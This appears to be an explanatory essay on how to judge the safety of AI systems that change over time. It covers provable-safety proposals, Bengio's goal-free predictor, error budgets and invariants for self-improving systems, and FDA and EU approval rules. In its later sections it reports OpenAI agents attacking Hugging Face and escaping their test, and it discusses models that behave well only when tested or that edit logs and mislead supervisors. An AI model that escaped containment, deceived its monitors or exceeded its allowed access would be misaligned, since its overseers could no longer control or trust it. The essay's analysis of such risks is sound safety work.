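Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs throughout the infrastructure that a dangerous AI might use. Their plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are hard to find. One program that checks proofs in a standard system of mathematics is only 300 lines long. An AI could write a program along with a proof that it meets a specification, and people could check the proof and run the program without trusting the AI. They would still have to trust the checker, the hardware and the specification.

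Tegmark and Omohundro call such programs proof-carrying code. They want computer chips that run nothing else, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers that check a formal contract before they act. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote. If terrorists then tried to spread an engineered virus, the chips wouldn't run their design software, the synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA and the drones wouldn't take off.

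Most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Networks would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn what they had learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, because they think the special strength of neural networks is learning a method, not carrying it out.

They also argue that this is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find one.

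This works for a computer whose every possible state the axioms describe, but not for the outside world. There, the theorem shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, and that world may not be ours. If the axioms don't limit how fast people can run, nobody can prove that the household robot is safe, but it may still be safe in a home where nobody runs. Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger argument when they say that, without a proof, people would have to rely on evidence that a clever adversary could manipulate.

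In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring bounds more than it supports requiring proof, because regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence from trials.

### A predictor with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose restricting the AI's purpose. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not pursue goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, support research into safer superintelligence, or act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

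As a guardrail for the household robot, the predictor would estimate the chance that each proposed action would injure someone and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. This is much more flexible than the braking rule, because the maker wouldn't have to list every way of hurting people in advance. But the result is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the predictor.

Even a predictor can influence events. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything.

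In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a formal safety case for the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the argument. Training would teach the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would also never reward it for the consequences of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people in a coordinated way over many answers. Training would not push it to do this, and would penalise the inaccuracies involved. Under stated assumptions, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is therefore extremely small.

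The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that people build around the predictor. The last gap is big because such agents are easy to build. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a user could ask the predictor how to reach a goal, follow its answer, report what happened and ask again. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that only "a trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent. A predictor with no goals of its own would remove one source of danger, but its users could still supply dangerous goals.

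### Whether any model is good enough

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed critique of these proposals. He mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

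Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expects that we could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods.

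Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make specified pathogens needs a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, not a simulation of the human body. That is much more achievable, but it wouldn't prevent the synthesiser from making a new pathogen that wasn't on the list.

Proponents also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against it. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to know only enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every possible plan.

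The best reply from advocates of provable safety is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. But writing the assumptions down is useful because other people can check them. Anyone who reads "people move at up to 2 metres per second" can point out that children run faster.

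In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), two engineers at Stanford, offer another way to cope with a poor model of a system. They point out that engineers couldn't fully describe jet engines and chemical plants, but learned to control them by continually measuring and correcting a few important quantities. They want to do the same with AI models while the models run. This requires knowing what to measure, and Landry expects control of a learning system to fail at that step.

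The objection is weaker when it rests on future revisions to physics. Yampolskiy's preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". But present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification could require the system to stay within those conditions. The robot's guarantee is much more likely to fail because of an undetected wet floor.

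### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this becomes difficult as systems become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something measurable, as the robot's maker did with a distance of half a metre. But a capable system trying hard to achieve something else may find ways to satisfy the measure and still do harm.

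Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with properties that are easy to state, such as "nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials". There is plenty of useful work of this kind to do. They note that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. Both replies are fair, but specifying what a superintelligence may do to the world is much harder than securing a computer.

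### When the system changes

A proof applies only to the system as analysed, so a change may invalidate it. How much has to be proved again depends on the design. The household robot can get a new route-planning network without a new proof, because the braking rule overrides any route. But new tyres may change its stopping distance, so the maker has to redo the calculation.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passed verification again. A monitor would check for signs that the world model was wrong, and a backup controller could take over if necessary. These are sensible precautions for a robot whose maker decides when to update it. A system that could rewrite its own braking rule would also need a proof that no change it can make will violate the rule.

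Someone also has to check that the proof describes the machine actually in the house. Dickson thinks this would take continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. That would help against later interference, but a buyer would still need a reason to believe the factory had built the machine correctly.

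### Competition and the British programme

Verified systems would have to compete with unverified ones. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so there would always be a reason to use the unverified system. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says LawZero has raised about $35 million. Training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would be expensive.

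Dalrymple and colleagues reply that verification should take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and tools, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model. This would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The instruction not to build systems whose safety can't be proved needs a government to enforce it, and eventually an international agreement.

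In 2024 David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations were originally supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA changed its plan because of progress in AI. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple called off a competition for a specialised machine-learning team because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills. The agency also cancelled a round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption proved wrong.

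Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and it has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. The projects' targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

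None of this shows that a gatekeeper wouldn't work. But the largest public effort to promote one no longer relies on other countries adopting it, and now focuses on protecting what a dangerous AI might attack.

### What AI-written proofs change

An American programme showed that verified software, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But people had to write the proofs, which took enormous effort that grew quickly with the size of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro later predicted, in 2023, that AI would soon be able to write the proofs they needed. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the human work required is no longer prohibitive.

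Proofs that take little effort to produce also make it more practical to verify a system again after each change. They are harder to cheat on than tests, because a program can pass tests by handling only the cases they include, while a proof has to cover every case.

They should help most in cybersecurity, because much of what a firewall's model has to describe is itself software. They help much less with the household robot. An AI could redo the braking calculation instantly for a far more complicated machine, but somebody would still have to find out how fast children run. Dickson predicted this in 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably help with proving much sooner than with modelling. Ammann now says of her own programme that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

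AI can help with the audit by suggesting unusual cases or finding situations where two specifications disagree. But no 300-line program can check whether a specification captures what people meant. Suppose an AI drafts the robot's specification and defines "moving" as "the wheels are turning". The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the robot could still hit someone with its arm. A careful reader would probably notice the mistake in a one-page specification. In one thousands of pages long, people would probably need another AI to look for such mistakes, and they would have to decide how far to trust that AI.

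## What "safe" can mean for a system that changes

A test describes only the system that somebody examined, and the system in use next month may have different weights, memory, tools or goals.

For this reason, people can disagree about whether an AI is safe while agreeing on every fact about it. A company that calls its model safe usually means that this version passed the company's tests. That could be true of a superintelligence even if Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can't be safe, because he means that no such system could keep changing indefinitely without ever making a catastrophic mistake.

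*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks systems by how much they can change about themselves while running. At the lowest level, a heating controller follows one fixed rule all winter. At the second, it adjusts its settings as it learns how quickly the house cools. At the third, it chooses between strategies and uses outside tools such as a weather forecast. At the fourth, it rearranges its own components. At the fifth, it revises its goals, for example by putting saving money ahead of keeping the house at 20 degrees. These levels don't measure whether a system can run without people, since a controller with a fixed rule can run alone for years.

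Changes can also interact. A system may remain stable when it only adjusts its settings or only switches between strategies, but become unstable when it does both at once. So a developer who tests a memory upgrade and a new tool separately doesn't know how the system will behave with both.

People who call a changing system safe may have any of four standards in mind.

| Standard | What someone has to show | What it covers |
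|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | This version passes these tests | One version |
| No worse than the last | Each version does at least as well as the one before, within a set margin | Each new version, relative to its predecessor |
| Invariant | No allowed change can take the system out of a set of safe states | Every version that allowed changes can produce |
| Bounded cumulative risk | The chance of even one failure, over all the changes, stays below a limit | The whole series, with a stated chance of failure |

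### Passing today's tests

A snapshot is the easiest standard to check, but it covers the least. Even "this version" can be ambiguous. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that evidence about one trained model doesn't cover the procedure that trained it, because running the procedure again would produce a different model.

Developers can test a system again after every change, but the new version is already acting while they test it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that whoever decides whether to permit a change needs to know beforehand whether the new version will be safe, and that no general method can establish this. He adds that certifying each version in turn never certifies that later versions will be safe.

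When people make the change, they can avoid the delay by testing the new version in isolation before they release it. The delay is a real problem for a system that rewrites its own memory or code as it works. Gumbau Mezquita is also right that a series of passes isn't a proof. A hundred passes are decent evidence about the next version if all the changes are of one kind, but poor evidence if the next change gives the system an ability that no earlier version had.

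### No worse than the last version

Comparing each version with the previous one suits the way engineers release software, and it means they don't have to say how safe is safe enough. The stepwise plan for aligning superintelligence relies on a similar comparison, since each system has to be at least as trustworthy as the one that helped build it.

In practice the comparison needs a margin, because tests are noisy and can't detect very small declines. Suppose the developer accepts any update that loses no more than 1% of the previous version's performance. After 100 updates that each lose the full 1%, the system retains 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original performance, even though it passed every comparison. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues (2021) with studying this problem in medical prediction models, where it is called "bio-creep".

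The developer can prevent this drift by also comparing every version with the original, which keeps the total decline within 1%. But the original becomes less useful for comparison as the system acquires new abilities. If the first version couldn't write software, the developer can't use it to judge how safely the fiftieth does.

Allowing only improvements is stricter, but here too noise can make a change look better than it is. Wu and colleagues simulated a system that repeatedly adjusted how it solved numerical problems, over 40 rounds. When the system adopted any change that looked better on eight sample problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one adopted change that was not an improvement.

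More samples would reduce noise, but they wouldn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. For example, if the owner of a customer-service AI scores it on how few complaints remain open, each version might score better than the last by making it harder to complain.

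A comparison with the last version also leaves out how much the system now does. If a new version makes half as many dangerous mistakes per decision, but its owner trusts it with ten times as many decisions, it will make five times as many dangerous mistakes in total.

### A condition that every change preserves

An invariant is a condition that, if true before an allowed change, is still true after it. Let *S* be the set of safe states and *U* the set of allowed updates, each of which turns one state into another. The standard has two parts:

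- The system starts in a safe state: *s*₀ ∈ *S*.
- Every allowed update takes every safe state to a safe state: for all *s* ∈ *S* and all *u* ∈ *U*, *u*(*s*) ∈ *S*.

If both are true, the system stays safe through any number of allowed updates in any order. The first update leaves it in *S*, so the second does too, and so on.

The household robot makes a good example. Let *v* be its top speed in metres per second and *d* its braking threshold in metres. Under the same assumptions as before about people, the sensor and the half-second stop, the robot is safe if

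*d* ≥ 2 + 0.45*v*.

*S* contains every pair of values that satisfies this. The robot starts just inside, with *v* = 1 and *d* = 2.5. Its maker could allow three kinds of update: installing a new route planner, lowering *v* or raising *d*, and raising *v* by 0.1 while raising *d* by 0.05. The third increases the required threshold by only 0.045, so it is always safe.

Raising *v* by 0.1 on its own isn't an allowed update, even though it would be safe the first time, when the robot would need a threshold of 2.495 and has 2.5. If the maker raised *v* by 0.1 again, the robot would need 2.54 and would no longer be safe. Similarly, the maker could safely lower *d* to 2.45 or raise *v* to 1.1, but not both. The invariant prevents such interactions because an allowed update must be safe from *every* safe state, not just the one in which somebody tested it.

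An invariant is much stronger than a series of tests, but it depends on the assumptions behind *S*. After forty of the permitted speed increases, the robot would have a top speed of 5 metres per second and a threshold of 4.5 metres, and the inequality would still be true. But to stop in half a second from that speed, it would have to slow down about as quickly as a falling object speeds up. A household robot probably couldn't do that, so it would run into people in the hall while still in *S*.

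Somebody also has to make sure that nothing outside *U* happens. That is feasible when the maker installs each update, but much harder if the system can write its own updates.

Authors differ most in their choice of *S*. Ellen's set would contain every state in which the machinery leaves us an environment we can survive in, while a company's might contain only those in which its chatbot refuses certain requests. Ellen's set is so hard to describe that nobody knows how to check whether an update preserves it.

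*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to use invariants in software that runs AI agents. At each release, a program checks every case in a simplified model of the software to confirm that no action can bypass the safety controls. The developers also run the checker on deliberately broken versions to show that it can reject them. The core no-bypass property held at every release, and one release added a capability without needing a new invariant. But that property no longer covered everything that mattered, and over six later releases the developers added six new families of invariants for things such as the agents' memory and the self-improvement process itself.

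### A limit on the total risk

Small risks accumulate if they stay the same size. If each of 1,000 independent updates has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the first update has a 0.5% chance, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on, the total chance of failure never exceeds 1%, however many updates follow. So a system can keep changing forever with a small total risk, as long as the risk of each change shrinks fast enough.

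The 1% limit holds even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Wu and colleagues use this rule to give a self-improving system a single error budget for all its updates. If the budget is 5%, their simplest schedule allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first update it tests, about 0.8% for the second, and about 0.0005% for the hundredth.

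This requirement tightens slowly as updates accumulate. Suppose an update really raises a system's accuracy by one percentage point, and the developer wants a 90% chance of confirming it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 240,000 test examples are enough for the first update, 500,000 for the hundredth, and just under a million for the millionth. The size of the improvement matters much more than the number of updates, because an improvement a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many examples.

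Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, is much more pessimistic about gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe. He requires both that the probabilities of accepting an unsafe update have a finite sum and that the system keep accepting good updates indefinitely. Without the second requirement, a gate could be perfectly safe by rejecting every update, but the system would never improve.

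Safe and unsafe updates are often hard to tell apart, so a gate strict enough to reject nearly every unsafe update will reject nearly every safe one too. In an example from Scrivens, the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. He calculates that if the chances of accepting an unsafe update add up to 1 over a million updates, the best possible gate could accept about 87 out of a million safe ones. A total of 1 is very lax where a failure could be fatal. With a total of 0.01, his formula gives about two.

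He proves that gates can escape this limit if they prove updates safe instead of classifying them. His simplest gate calculates how far the system is from unsafe behaviour and how much a change to its parameters could alter what it does, then accepts only changes too small to cover that distance. When he tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted about 35% of the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones. But the guarantee depended on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes in its parameters. Without those estimates, it covered only updates with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers, far fewer than developers change when they train a model.

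Scrivens reaches such a different conclusion from Wu and colleagues because they make different assumptions about the evidence. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a developer who is unsure about an update can collect more examples until they can tell the good updates from the bad ones. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap by a fixed amount in everything the gate can see, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues' assumption fits an ordinary error rate, while Scrivens's fits a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

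Under either assumption, somebody has to know how large each risk is. A developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less than once in 100,000 trials. Researchers can run that many trials of a spam filter, but not of an AI that might seize power. The budget also covers only the updates, but a system that never changes can still fail while it runs, and that risk accumulates too.

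People could also stop updating the system. Scrivens says a self-improving system has no natural stopping point, but its owners can choose one. Fifty updates with a 0.1% risk each carry a total risk of about 5%, even though the risk per update never shrinks. That is still far too high for a fatal risk, but the risk per update has to keep shrinking only if people want to improve the system forever.

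### Whether the standard may change

All four standards assume that the meaning of "safe" stays the same as the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that it has to. The evidence that a system is safe should change as the system does, but if the criterion also changed to match whatever the system did, it would "certify everything vacuously". For example, a robot that started gently bumping into people would still count as safe, because the criterion would have changed to allow gentle bumps.

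But people's values and circumstances change, and a standard that was once sensible may become a bad one. Half a metre may be a reasonable distance to keep from an adult but too little from a baby who has just learned to crawl. The safety standards of 1950 allowed lead in petrol and paint. A powerful AI that had enforced them ever since would have done a lot of harm, and one that had enforced the moral standards of 1950 might have done more.

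Chin and colleagues give another reason to allow revision. On their account, being in control includes being able to change your goals as well as choose them. If they are right, adopting a safety standard that nobody could revise would mean losing control, however well the AI obeyed it.

The two arguments are compatible. Gumbau Mezquita objects to a standard that follows the system, and Chin and colleagues object to goals that people can't change. A fixed procedure for revising the standard is meant to address both objections. For example, the rules might say that only an elected body can change the standard, that the AI being judged has no vote, and that the old standard remains in force for a year after any change. The fixed criterion is then that the system meets the current standard and that every change to the standard followed the procedure. The "meta-contracts" that Tegmark and Omohundro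 propose would work roughly like this.

Wu and colleagues build a modest version into their scheme. The system can rewrite its model and training code, but not the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has spent. Changing any of those requires a separate justification, and evidence gathered under the old rule doesn't count as permission. The self-improvement process in *Falsifiable Release Gates* goes further, since it can only tighten its own limits. This defends well against gradual loosening, but people would have to correct any rule that turns out to be too strict.

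Any such procedure depends on the people who run it. An AI with no vote could still persuade those who have one, and no voting rule can show whether a majority changed its mind because it learned something or because a machine misled it. Revisions can also drift, as updates can. If each year's revision relaxed the standard by 1%, the standard would be 37% as strict after a century, even though every step was properly approved. Comparing each proposal with the original standard as well as the current one would at least make the drift visible.

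Another question is who may revise the procedure itself. The United States Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to approve any amendment, including one that would change this requirement. That has worked tolerably well among people, who are roughly similar in their powers of persuasion. We can't assume it would work as well if one participant were far more persuasive than all the others.

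### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, we can't say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it, though much of this discussion assumes we can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it, so the only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious sites.

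They limit the claim mainly to misuse and make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

Safety engineers outside AI already think this way. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, including whether it could evade human control.

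The downstream approach has a great advantage for a changing system. A mail scanner can catch a malicious link regardless of which model wrote the message, so nobody has to reapprove the scanner when a company releases a new model. The disadvantage is that a model can become dangerous without changing, for example when somebody connects it to a bank account.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to loss of control. They describe two steps by which AI could escape control. Growing capability gives it power, and power then lets it act against us. Alignment research tries to block the second step by giving powerful systems good aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They suggest giving each system only the access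 its job requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and adding circuit breakers that automatically stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory.

Chin and colleagues go a step further from the model, because their account of control starts with what people want to do rather than what they can make machines do. They list four requirements. For example, a city that wants to keep its residents fed has to be able to choose that goal and revise it later. It needs a working loop for detecting shortages, deciding what to do and acting. It needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances, such as a failed harvest. Finally, the goals of the shops, hauliers and ordering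 software involved have to fit well enough with the city's own.

On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on whose control we mean. A supermarket chain might be in control of its deliveries while the city has lost control of its food supply. People can also lose control without the AI gaining it. If the ordering software breaks down and nobody remembers how to order food without it, the city has lost control even though the software has no goals. Chin and colleagues therefore think AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control.

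This usefully corrects the habit of treating control as a contest between people and a machine. Its weakness is that people who gradually learned to want only what the machines would provide would still reliably achieve their goals. Chin and colleagues could reply that they count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure of goal-setting. But then someone has to judge which goals are productive, and people influenced by a machine might judge badly.

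The AI Futures Project thinks outside safeguards will stop working once AI becomes capable enough. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that such safeguards are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. But it compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still check whether their own employees are working for the enemy, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

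Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their view after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession is important because no customer was using those agents. If safety depends on how institutions use a model, those institutions have to include the company that builds and tests it.

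They still think extra spending on outside control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They say that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at concealing what they did. That is a fair reading of this incident, but the AI Futures Project's objection concerns systems that would conceal their actions well.

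By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for a broad range of defences that included alignment but centred on society's ability to withstand harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on every developer aligning its model properly. They also think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Their position accommodates the AI Futures Project's concern but doesn't treat it as central.

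Both sides' arguments depend on whether the AI can change its own setting. A model that writes phishing emails has no access to the scanner that reads them, so we can judge the scanner separately. But if an AI can edit its own logs, mislead its supervisor or break into the computer that monitors it, its setting may change too. An invariant would then have to describe the model and the setting together, and *U* would have to include everything the model could do to the setting. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, they did things that the test's designers hadn't included.

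## How regulators and engineers approve systems that keep changing

Regulators already approve some products that will change after they go on sale. Usually the manufacturer has to say beforehand what it will change and how it will test each change, and any other change needs a new approval. These limits are a rough version of an invariant, checked by tests rather than proved.

### Change plans for medical devices

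The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices. Most are locked, which means they don't learn from the patients they are used on. A manufacturer that retrains a device's model generally has to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

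A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer apply once, for the device and a list of future changes together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, in enough detail to test it, and says whether people or software will carry it out.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance and release the update.
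- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer can break the law by departing from its authorised plan, and the agency can then seize the device.

In one hypothetical FDA example, an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new authorisation. In a second scenario, retraining doesn't reduce false alarms, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to sell the monitor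 for that purpose, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

That seems right, but the review happens only because the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. A model that cut false alarms as planned but also gained an ability nobody noticed would pass. This hardly matters for an alarm, but it matters a lot for a general-purpose model, whose unnoticed abilities may be the dangerous ones.

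*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 along with a plan for future changes. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. For the new version to pass, testing had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, both at finding the disease and at ruling it out.

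The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the old version found 34 and the new one found 37. Of the 217 who didn't, the old version wrongly flagged 29 and the new one 26. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. The paper acknowledges that so small a difference could be luck, but the plan didn't require an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, well within the margin.

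To stop small losses from adding up over many updates, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent previous version. Reusing the same 300 patients for every test is a harder problem. They make a fair test of one update, but a manufacturer that tried fifty updates on them and kept the ones that scored well would gradually fit the device to those patients.

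Change plans are still fairly uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The agency recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes, all within the device's intended use. It will consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, points out that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will want.

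A device with a fixed model can also become less safe, because the model slowly loses accuracy as patients, equipment and medical practice change. *AEGIS* warns that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture this decline, because gradual deterioration isn't a reportable event.

### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment.

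Under the same article, changes to a system that goes on learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the assessment must also have examined them. But Khan and Saeed point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. A provider therefore has a reason to describe them broadly to avoid later assessments.

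CERRE, a think tank whose series on the AI Act had support from Apple and Microsoft, gives an example of what the rule can miss in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A hospital buys several AI systems from different companies. One rates how risky surgery would be for each patient. Another monitors patients afterwards and sounds its alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first company then retrains its system on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and the ratings become more accurate. But "high-risk" now means something slightly different, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The combination may have become more dangerous, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

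AI agents pose a different problem for the rule. A general office assistant might start ranking job candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. CERRE argues that the Act's rules on changes of purpose don't suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. General-purpose systems also usually lack an initial assessment of a stated purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change.

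As of December 2026, the duty to reassess high-risk systems doesn't yet bind anyone in practice. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Significant changes to medical devices can already require a new assessment under separate EU law. Other duties began on 2 December 2026, including a ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

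High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to sell a system early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Fibresolve's new version falls back on the old one when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. Aviation engineers use a more general form of fallback, called run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks how close the aircraft is to a limit. If the aircraft gets too close, a much simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

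Some F-16 fighters have a ground-collision system that works on this principle, with the pilot as the complex controller. The computer keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path is about to meet the ground, the computer takes over, flies the manoeuvre and hands control back. The system has saved pilots who had lost consciousness.

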